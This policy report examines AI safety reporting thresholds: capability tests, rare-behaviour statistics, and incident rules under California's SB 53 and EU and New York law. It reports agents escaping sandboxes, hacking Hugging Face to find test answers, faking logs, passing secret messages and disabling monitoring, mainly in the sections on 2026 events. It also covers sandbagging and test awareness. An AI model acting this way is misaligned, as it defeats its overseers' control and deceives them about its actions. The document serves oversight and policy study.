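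Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, not with human experts, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how dangerous its capabilities were. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model did better than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison favored the model on the virology test, because the humans had taken a harder version.

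Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria. No company gave an example question, fully described how it had tried to get the best performance from the model, or specified which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan something difficult.

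All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the companies could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues sent their scores to the companies for comment before finalising them. The comparison covered only benchmarks, not studies in which people try to do a task with a model's help. The researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. The comparison is more than a year old and does not cover newer reports.

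### How far below the threshold

Readers can judge how soon a developer might need stronger safeguards only if they know how far its model is below a threshold, how fast the capability is growing and how uncertain the measurement is.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) includes a threshold that a model reaches if it can solve, half the time, cybersecurity challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote the document for a hypothetical developer and does not present it as its own recommendation.

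Suppose a developer's best model manages challenges of 3.2 hours, which is 40% of the threshold, and that this length doubles every four months as the developer improves its models. The time until a model crosses the threshold is:

months = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

This gives 4 × log₂(8 ÷ 3.2) = 4 × log₂(2.5), or about 5.3 months. The result changes a lot with the starting point.

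| Current level | Months until a model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 5% of the threshold | 17.3 |
| 20% | 9.3 |
| 40% | 5.3 |
| 80% | 1.3 |
| 95% | 0.3 |

A developer could describe all five models as below the threshold. If the measured 40% could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true level is between 20% and 80%, and models would cross the threshold in about six weeks to nine months. The calculation also assumes that progress continues at the same speed. A finished model does not improve by itself, but a better harness can improve its results.

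Some thresholds, such as "meaningful help to a novice", have no such scale, so it is unclear what reaching 40% of one would mean. A developer could still report which of its warning signs the model had and had not shown. Anthropic already published a threshold for individual biology tests in 2025, while OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues recommended that developers publicly explain how such results would combine to change their conclusion, without having to commit to a rigid formula.

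The choice of test can also determine whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. o3 would therefore have exceeded a 50% threshold on the first version but not on the second.

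The easier version did not show the progress from o1 to o3, possibly because it had become too easy to separate the two models. This could matter for the EU exemption, which depends partly on whether a new model scores higher than an old one. One test would not have decided the exemption, since the Code requires several comparisons and a margin for measurement error, but a developer could still reach the wrong conclusion without hiding any results.

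Developers can also report uncertainty. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model had reached that level. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure, the public would have learned about the danger more than three weeks later.

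### Properties without a threshold

Some properties of a model determine how far people can trust its test results and safeguards, even though they aren't dangerous by themselves. One is monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a monitor can catch a model that writes that it intends to cheat. The monitor has much less evidence if the model cheats without mentioning it.

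OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before release. The company has depended on it more since July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. It now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal uses where they have tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

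Capability thresholds are usually triggered when an ability rises, but monitorability is a concern when it falls. If a new model were no better at cyberattacks than the last one but much harder to monitor, its cyber rating would stay the same even though one of the main safeguards against an attack had weakened. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no minimum level for monitorability, although it requires safeguards for High and Critical models to withstand any tendency the company discovers in a model to undermine them. The EU Code's examples of what developers should tell the AI Office include a model's reasoning becoming less readable. Neither California's basic items nor its list of summaries mentions monitorability.

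Awareness of being tested has a similar effect. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. It misbehaves at its usual rate in the other 20%, so testers see bad behaviour in only 2% of all tests. A report could give that figure accurately, but readers who took it as the rate in real tasks would underestimate misbehaviour by a factor of five.

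A model can also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research category, without a High or Critical level. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, it plans to use a test method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. The EU Code counts a model's ability to recognise tests as a possible source of risk and requires developers to minimise deception during testing. But it doesn't require a separate tier for test awareness, because tiers are for the risks that test awareness may contribute to, such as loss of control.

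Companies have sometimes reported on these properties anyway. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covered sandbagging, the model's awareness of its situation, and whether its written reasoning reflected how it reached its answers. Google DeepMind also tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason about itself and its surroundings. Without a threshold, though, there is no set point at which a bad result requires a developer to strengthen its safeguards.

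### Why developers keep reports short

Developers have good reasons to leave out some details. An example question about a biological weapon could teach readers something dangerous, and a method for getting the best performance from a model could help an attacker get it too. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. Test methods may also be commercially valuable. Reed and colleagues considered all of these possible reasons for the gaps they found, but did not establish which ones applied.

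Developers also sometimes test under heavy time pressure before a release. In 2025, OpenAI expected to release improved models more often, so it planned to rely on tests it could repeat quickly and to investigate more deeply from time to time. A report on a minor update may be shorter just because there was less to report.

Some of these concerns have practical solutions. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example question with the pathogen's name removed, which reveals little and leaves the rest of the test usable. If the full method is too sensitive to publish, an independent evaluator could check it and state publicly whether it followed good practice.

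The danger of publishing details also justifies withholding a test's contents much more than withholding its basic statistics. Nobody can build a weapon from the number of questions in a test, a confidence interval or the average score of human experts. Developers could often copy the number of questions and the human scores from the paper that introduced the test. A model's distance from a threshold is a harder case, because an attacker could use it to choose which model to try. A developer could reduce that risk by publishing a broad range and giving the exact figure only to regulators.

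California's redaction rules are unlikely to settle these questions. The law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can leave out a detail without redacting it, and therefore without having to justify the omission.

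## Which rare behaviours and incidents go unreported?

Suppose a model shows an unwanted behaviour once in every 5,000 runs. Its developer could test it honestly and publish every result without mentioning the behaviour, because a test of ordinary size would probably not produce it. After release, the behaviour could appear every day. Whether anyone outside the company hears about it then depends on incident-reporting rules, which have their own thresholds.

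### What 500 clean runs show

If test runs are independent of each other, the chance that none of them shows the behaviour is:

chance of missing it = (1 − rate)^(number of runs)

The imaginary model shows the behaviour in about 1 in 5,000 runs, so the chance of seeing no cases in 500 runs is (1 − 1/5,000)^500, or about 90%. If ten developers each ran this test, about nine would see no cases. A million uses after release would still produce about 200.

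A developer with 500 clean runs can calculate only an upper bound on the true rate. A rate of 0.6% would produce 500 clean runs only 5% of the time, so 0.6% is the 95% upper bound. This is 30 times the true rate of 1 in 5,000, which the developer doesn't know. Dividing 3 by the number of runs, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same bound.

| Clean runs | Chance of seeing nothing if the rate is 1 in 5,000 | 95% upper bound on the rate | Cases in a million uses at that bound |
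|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 500 | 90% | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 37% | 0.06% | 600 |
| 15,000 | 5% | 0.02% | 200 |

The developer would need about 15,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. That many runs is feasible for short questions but expensive for long, multi-step tasks.

Readers learn even less from a result reported as "0%". If the developer rounds to whole numbers, 49 cases in 10,000 runs become 0%, although that rate would mean 4,900 cases in a million uses. No cases in 50 runs also becomes 0%, but the upper bound on the rate is then almost 6%. The developer could avoid the confusion by reporting the number of cases and the number of runs, which it already has.

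In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model misbehaves in either 1% or 0.5% of runs, and both rates seem equally likely before testing. After 520 clean runs, the odds are nearly 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result moves the odds only to 1.3 to 1. If they are the imaginary model's rate and half that rate, 500 clean runs would raise the probability of the lower one from 50% to 51%.

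Clean results are therefore good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. Kaur compared eight sets of safety tests with this standard and found them large enough for frequent kinds of harm, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. More skilful testing can help more than extra questions. In a made-up example from Kaur, a team of testers would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If that team tried once and failed to break a model, the result would provide about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean answers to ordinary questions about a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. A developer would first have to show that its testers were that good.

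All of this assumes that the test resembles real use and that the model does not recognise it as a test.

### Forecasting behaviour that tests have not shown

Researchers can estimate how likely rare behaviours are without waiting for them to happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time and still have a small chance of answering it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without ever seeing the model produce it.

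That chance varies a lot between requests, and most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest chances. Jones and colleagues found that these highest values grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases. They convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The line then predicts a chance of about 1 in 50 for the worst of 100,000.

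In their experiments on misuse, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast the worst single request across a range of test sizes, they underestimated the risk about a third of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could persuade a developer that a model is safe to release.

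The method has only worked on a limited scale. The largest simulated deployments had a thousand times as many requests as the test, while popular models receive billions of requests a day. The researchers also drew the test and later requests from the same source, but in real use, attackers change their approach when one fails and ordinary users find new purposes for a model.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that testing one answer per request can miss much of a model's harmful behaviour. They put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models. Counting only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests and Phi-4 to 1.0%. When they generated 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Phi-4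 to 27%, so two models with similar scores on an ordinary test differed greatly in their rare behaviour.

Since 10,000 answers per request is too many for routine testing, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, generated answers from the altered version and corrected for the change. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original counts as a thousandth of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. But slight rewording of a request could change its probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one request may be far off for similar ones. The technique also requires altering the model's internal activity, so outsiders who can only send requests can't use it.

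Newer methods try to reduce the computation further. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but regularly shift computation to partly written answers that seem more likely to end in a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for comparing such methods. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate of zero for something that does happen has infinite error. The proposed score stays finite and can penalise underestimates more than overestimates.

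To understand and prevent a rare behaviour, a developer also needs examples of it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing realistic ones. None of the earlier training methods it examined beat a simple baseline, which generates answers until enough of them show the behaviour and then fine-tunes the model on those. The baseline therefore needs real examples first, which are hard to find when the behaviour is rare.

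Most of this research concerns single answers or multiple-choice questions. The imaginary model's behaviour occurs in whole attempts at a task, which may involve hundreds of steps, and there is less evidence that the forecasts work there. Still, a developer can now learn something from testing about behaviour it has not yet seen. California requires a developer that has run such a forecast to summarise it only if it forms part of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk.

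### What California counts as an incident

Once a model is in use, including inside the company that built it, a different cutoff applies. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's collection lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become reality;
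- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

The fourth kind counts only if it happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three kinds of critical safety incident all require harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model, the theft alone would not qualify. If an agent escaped its developer's control and shut down a hospital's billing system, that would not qualify either, unless somebody was hurt or the damage exceeded the catastrophic threshold of $1 billion.

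The fourth kind is the only one that can provide an early warning, but the act does not define "deceptive techniques" or specify how much the risk must increase, or from what baseline. The developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies. If it decides that the event does not, it files nothing, and the state may never learn about it. Members of the public can also submit reports, and the act protects certain employees who raise concerns, but they must first know about the event.

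A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

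Even a reported incident may stay unknown to the public. Incident reports to the California Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public records requests, and the Office publishes only anonymised, combined information once a year. Its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual publication as due on 1 January 2027.

### Europe and New York

Europe's Code of Practice covers more kinds of event than California's list. The largest difference is that a serious cybersecurity breach can qualify even if nobody was injured. Signatories have two days to report their model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline starts when the developer learns that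 its model was involved.

New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's four kinds of incident, but gives developers 72 hours to report them instead of 15 days. The version legislators first passed had the same 72-hour deadline but a broader definition of an incident. It also covered certain events that caused no harm but gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request.

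### Five events of 2026

No court or agency has formally ruled on whether any of these events met California's definition. The last column is a reading of the statute based on public information.

| Event | Who disclosed it | Does the California text cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Clearly not as harm; uncertain as deception |
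| Claude models enter three outside organisations | Anthropic in July | Clearly not, unless they deceived Anthropic |
| Incidents involving Australian government websites | California's complaint against OpenAI cites them | Clearly not as harm; too little is public on deception |
| 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs | UK AI Security Institute | Clearly not, unless they also got around the developer's controls |
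| OpenAI's internal agents can disable monitoring | OpenAI in early October | Uncertain |

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. It confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's answers.

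IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents stole credentials and ran their own code on its servers. Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests.

Nobody has reported a death or injury, and the known damage is far below $1 billion, so the first three kinds of incident do not apply. The fourth is harder to rule out. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR's investigation found the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like a deceptive technique for getting around monitoring.

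SB 53's exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion applies to a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. On this reading, the exclusion would cover at most an agent's hacking of its assigned target, not its attempts to hide its activity from OpenAI. Someone could answer that a hacking test naturally encourages stealth. Even then, it would be unclear whether the faked logs showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

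California's officials took a different view. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". His statement was not a formal ruling, and he made it about two weeks before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. A spokesperson later said the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

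The other cases are further from the definition. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had left their testing environments and entered three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. If the models attacked the wrong targets and did nothing to hide it from Anthropic, none of the four kinds applies. Mission Local also concluded that SB 53 did not cover these breaches.

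The incidents involving Australian government websites appear in a lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November. Access to a site such as a Medicare portal could expose people's health records. But SB 53 covers death, bodily injury and very large property damage, so a serious privacy breach could affect millions of people without counting as a critical safety incident.

The UK AI Security Institute's result, by contrast, comes from tests. The behaviour appeared in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, which is common enough for a fairly small test to catch. SB 53's fourth kind of incident concerns deception of the developer and its controls. A model that breaks the rules of an outside institute's test has not necessarily deceived the developer or subverted its controls, and the exclusion applies if the institute designed the test to provoke such actions. The state would therefore not learn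 of this finding through incident reports. The developer might have to include it in a risk summary, but only if it used the result in its own assessment.

The internal agents fit the fourth kind better. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had found its internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not help OpenAI. The state would still have to show that the agents had used deception, rather than merely been able to turn monitoring off, and that this materially increased catastrophic risk.

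### Twenty-seven incidents or eighty

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that the company had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK. If both numbers are right, OpenAI had not told the public about at least 53 incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the larger figure also exceeds the number outside researchers had found.

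The allegations remain unproven, and the 80 incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. An agent that reached the internet without permission during a test might count as an incident. The gap also doesn't show that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rule, because the rule covers only four kinds of incident. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

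The larger number came out only through something like a criminal investigation of one company's records, or at least the efforts of a determined attorney general. KQED raised the same problem in July, pointing out that other developers' silence did not mean their models had never escaped.

### Reporting near misses

The main alternative is to require reports of near misses, in which serious harm could have happened but did not. Reporting would then depend on what failed rather than on the amount of damage, which may depend on luck. For example, the same escape could lead an agent to five test datasets or to a hospital's systems.

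SB 53 itself supports this. The Legislature wrote in its findings that incident reports should help the government respond if frontier models develop capabilities that may threaten the public. Such capabilities can become visible long before anyone is hurt. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) and a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment describe the act as a way to generate evidence for later policy and conclude that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

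OpenAI has tried something similar voluntarily. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag an event. Investigators then decide whether to disclose it, and sort cases by how much work they need. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but has no deadline for complex ones.

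None of the published examples would clearly qualify under SB 53. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a test in October 2025 in which a model had to cite public information. When it could not find what it needed, it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite that file. In April 2026, a group of agents had trouble sharing files, so one put them on the public internet and sent the others a link. Nobody was hurt in either case, but both show agents working around a limit, which other developers may want to test for.

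The events OpenAI left out show the weakness of voluntary reporting. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki, and CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* says that OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose the takeover. OpenAI later said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Either reason could be sensible in a single case, but the second would let a company stop reporting a problem just because it keeps happening. OpenAI also warned that its six reports were incomplete and did not show how often models misbehave.

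A near-miss rule that required a report for every occurrence would give regulators too many near-identical reports. If people used the imaginary model ten million times a day, its rare behaviour would occur about 2,000 times a day. A monthly count, with the number of runs and a few examples, would be more useful. Companies would then file separate reports only for new kinds of failure or for events that affected somebody outside the company.

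Someone would also have to define a near miss. If an agent tries to get around an access restriction and gives up, the attempt may be ordinary persistence or the first sign of a model that ignores restrictions. A broad definition would cover both, while a narrow one would give the developer as much discretion as SB 53 does now. Some reports would have to stay confidential at first, because a detailed account of an escape could help others repeat it before the developer has fixed the flaw.

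The most awkward problem with reporting is that developers who monitor carefully will find more near misses and look worse. OpenAI itself gave investigators the figure of 80 incidents, which is now part of the case against it. A company watching that case might conclude that it is safer to investigate less. Confidential reporting or some protection from penalties could reduce this problem, but might also shield careless companies.

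OpenAI has proposed a narrower change to SB 53, quoted by Engadget, that would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal drops the requirement of death or injury and applies during evaluations, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. As quoted, though, it would require developers only to monitor for such conduct, not to report it.

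An incident on 20 September shows what a report could add to monitoring. According to California's complaint, as described by IBTimes UK, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but did not automatically stop the training run, which continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

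## Should reporting thresholds be high or low?

California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that voluntary reports from AI companies were not consistent or sufficient across the industry, and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". They also wanted to spare companies behind the frontier from reporting. A low threshold produces more reporting and a high one spares more companies, so the choice depends on how much of a burden an extra entry is and how likely it is to matter.

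### What another entry costs

Small developers have the strongest case for a high threshold. A large company can hire people to document its models, while at a start-up or university the engineers who train a model may also have to fill in the forms. Before the EU settled its form for training summaries, Hugging Face supported a draft from Mozilla and the think tank Open Future in *EU Training Data Transparency*, and warned that complicated requirements could exclude well-meaning developers with few resources.

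Hugging Face particularly liked naming only the largest websites. It gave the example of FineWeb, a public dataset with pages from 4 million web domains. The 1,000 largest domains contain 13% of the pages, and the 10,000 largest contain 28%. A developer can produce such a list without guessing what readers will want to know, and readers can look up the sites themselves. But the final EU form allows a small firm to list only 1,000 domains. If such a firm scraped the same pages, 87% of them would come from websites it had not named, so readers would get a fair picture of the typical content but see almost none of the unusual content.

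The cost argument is weaker for large companies. Bommasani and colleagues point out that these companies already produce much of the information for their own use, so sharing it costs little extra. They add that governments can reduce the cost further by not asking for the same thing twice. The extra cost is probably small for test scores and lists of datasets. It is higher for the explanations readers need to understand them, because lawyers and security staff would want to check those explanations before publication.

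Nobody has published a good estimate of what one more entry in an AI report costs, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has estimated the cost of extra reports on chemicals. According to its *Changes to Reporting Requirements for Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2023), a stricter rule would add 623 to 2,015 reports a year and cost $3.3 million to $10.7 million in the first year. That is about $5,300 per extra report, falling to about $2,500 in later years. Most public comments on the rule addressed these estimates, and most of those called the estimates too low.

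### A break-even example

Some invented numbers show when a lower threshold is worth its cost. Suppose it adds forty entries to a report, at $5,000 each, for a total of $200,000. Suppose also that one of them might reveal a danger that would cause a loss of $1 billion, and that disclosing it would prevent a tenth of that loss, or $100 million. The extra entries are worth their cost if:

chance of revealing the danger × $100 million > $200,000

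The chance that at least one of the forty entries reveals the danger must therefore exceed 0.2%. That is 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000, per entry.

By this calculation, even entries that are very unlikely to matter are worth reporting when the possible loss is so large. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the loss were $10 million, the chance would have to exceed 20% to justify reporting. The least certain assumption is that disclosure prevents a tenth of the loss, because somebody has to read the entry, understand it and act on it in time.

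Readers also have limited time. Suppose a regulator can study ten entries, and the old report had ten, with a 1% chance of revealing such a danger. On average, that report prevented $1 million in losses. The developer now mixes in the forty new entries, and the regulator picks ten of the fifty at random, which leaves a one in five chance of studying the entry that matters. If the new entries together have a 0.2% chance of revealing a danger, the longer report prevents only $240,000 in losses on average, and it also cost more to write. The new entries would need a 5% chance of revealing a danger to be worth their cost.

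The developer could instead put the ten main entries first and the other forty in a searchable appendix. The regulator would still study the main ten and might have a one in ten chance of finding a danger listed in the appendix.

| How the regulator reads the report | Chance the forty entries must have of revealing the danger |
|---|---|
| Studies all fifty entries | 0.2% |
| Studies the main ten, with a one in ten chance of finding a danger in the appendix | 2% |
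| Picks ten of the fifty at random | 5% |

The worry that important findings get lost among trivial ones is therefore partly about how developers organise their reports. Hugging Face made a similar point about training data, arguing that if one format had to cover everything from scraped websites to purchased datasets, the details that matter for each kind of data could get lost.

### Crying wolf

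Banks have decades of experience with this problem. US banks must report every cash transaction over $10,000, and criminals get around the rule by splitting large deposits into smaller ones. In 1996 the US therefore added a second kind of report, for any activity a bank considers suspicious. The authorities left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not plan around it.

The economist Előd Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled how banks respond. In his model, a bank pays a fine if the government proves a case of money laundering that the bank did not report, but it pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. The bank will report even a transfer that looks innocent if:

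cost of a report < chance that it is money laundering anyway × chance that the government proves it × fine

Suppose filing a report costs a bank $100, a transfer that looks innocent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being money laundering, and the government would prove one in ten such cases. If the fine for failing to report laundering is above $1 million, the bank saves money by reporting every transfer. The reports then no longer help investigators decide where to look. If the fine is too low, the bank has no reason to monitor its customers. Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first and then fall.

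Takáts found that American data fit this pattern. Suspicious activity reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, as fines rose. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency that collects the reports complained that institutions were filing them to protect themselves, whether or not they suspected anything. But prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, and the comparison assumes that the amount of money laundering stayed about the same, which is hard to check.

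Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Pressure to report more can produce useful reports as well as noise. Perhaps inspections work better than fines for missed cases because inspectors can also see how well a bank monitors its customers.

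Takáts treats banks as honest informants about their customers. The comparison with AI fails because AI developers report on themselves, and a bad result may cost them sales or help someone sue them, so they are more likely to report too little than too much. The number of reports is also very different. If OpenAI had reported all of the more than 80 incidents in California's complaint, officials could have read them in a few days, whereas American financial institutions were filing hundreds of thousands of reports a year by 2004.

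Takáts proposed charging banks a fee for each report. This would be a bad idea for AI as long as under-reporting is a bigger problem than over-reporting. He also proposed guaranteeing banks that report well a period without fines. This would suit AI developers better, although a regulator would need some way to judge which developers report well.

### A reason not to look

A developer that has to publish every result has a motive to avoid tests that could make its model look bad. Exploratory research would probably suffer most, because researchers often run dozens of rough tests to see whether a problem deserves a proper study. No one has measured how often AI companies skip tests for this reason.

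A higher threshold only partly removes a developer's motive to avoid testing. The developer can test freely while its models are far below the threshold. Once a model gets close, another test could trigger expensive safeguards, so the developer has the strongest reason to avoid testing when the results matter most.

In Takáts's model, a bank cannot report a transfer it does not monitor, and it keeps monitoring only because it can also be fined for what it fails to notice. This suggests a different solution, which is to back the duty to report results with a duty to test. The EU Code of Practice requires testing for models in its higher class. But under SB 53, a large developer can drop an awkward test by leaving it out of the next version of its own framework, as long as it justifies any material change.

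### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Companies often object to disclosure because it could help competitors or criminals. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld the size and training details of GPT-4 in 2023. A rival that learns which data gave a model some ability can copy that ability without paying for the research, and an attacker who learns which safeguard fails can exploit the failure. Publication also can't be undone, whereas a government that sets its threshold too high can lower it later.

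Rightsholders want disclosure because they cannot enforce their copyright if they don't know who has used their work. The European Commission accepted this argument when it designed the EU form, and linked disclosure to rightsholders' right to an effective legal remedy. More than 430 people and organisations had answered its first consultation in 2024, and 111 commented on later plans, including rightsholders' organisations and AI companies. The Commission decided to ask for specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights, and to let companies keep secret how they select and prepare their data. Mozilla and Open Future had taken a similar view of the law. Hugging Face argued that trade secrets deserved consideration but not "absolute deference".

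Bommasani and colleagues think that most of the conflict between secrecy and transparency is avoidable. If competitors already know something, a company loses little by publishing it. It can share more sensitive information with the government if the government can keep it safe. General descriptions of a risk rarely help attackers, especially if other models have already shown the same risk. Details of a specific weakness should go first to the people who can fix it. They argue that AI companies are still far from the best possible balance, so they could be more transparent with little or no harm to secrecy or security.

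This seems right for much of what is missing today, such as the number of runs in a test. It is less convincing for the exact mix of training data, which competitors would like to know. Confidential reporting also works only if governments can protect the collected secrets, which would attract foreign spies.

One compromise is SB 53's rule that developers must normally mark and justify their redactions. They cannot redact a result just because it is embarrassing. Suppose a large developer's model helped testers work with a pathogen, and the developer removes the pathogen's name from its published report for public safety. An expert can object if the stated reason makes no sense, and an investigator can later check the original text.

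The compromise has a weakness, because the developer first judges which redactions are necessary and the act does not require it to send the state the full text. The developer must keep that text for five years, but if nobody investigates in that time, outsiders might never check the redactions. A rule could require visible redactions in the public version, as California does, and a full report to the regulator, like the one the AI Office receives under the EU Code.

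### Small concentrations of PFAS

Supporters of low thresholds can point out that nobody knows in advance which small things will matter. Few people would have guessed that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Chemical regulators have faced a similar problem with PFAS, a large group of synthetic chemicals that break down very slowly.

American factories and other facilities report their releases and waste to a public database called the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress began adding PFAS to it in 2020, with a reporting threshold of 100 pounds a year for each chemical. But under a general exemption, facilities could still ignore a chemical that made up less than 1% of a product they used, or less than 0.1% if it caused cancer.

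The exemption applied to small concentrations, which can still amount to large quantities. EPA gave the example of a company that buys 100,000 pounds of a product containing 0.9% PFAS. That is 900 pounds of PFAS, nine times the reporting threshold, but the supplier did not have to mention the PFAS. Similarly, the EU's 3% cutoff allows the imaginary developer to leave out its 200 billion tokens of laboratory protocols.

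Facilities filed very few reports on PFAS while the exemption applied. Kelley Drye's *EPA Requires TRI Reporting of Small Concentrations of PFAS* counted 92 reports in 2021, out of nearly 76,000 for all chemicals, while EPA counted 87. Most PFAS reports came from manufacturers and waste sites, so EPA suspected that companies using PFAS in their products were relying on the exemption. It removed the exemption for PFAS from the 2024 reporting year, reasoning that even small releases of such long-lasting chemicals can build up.

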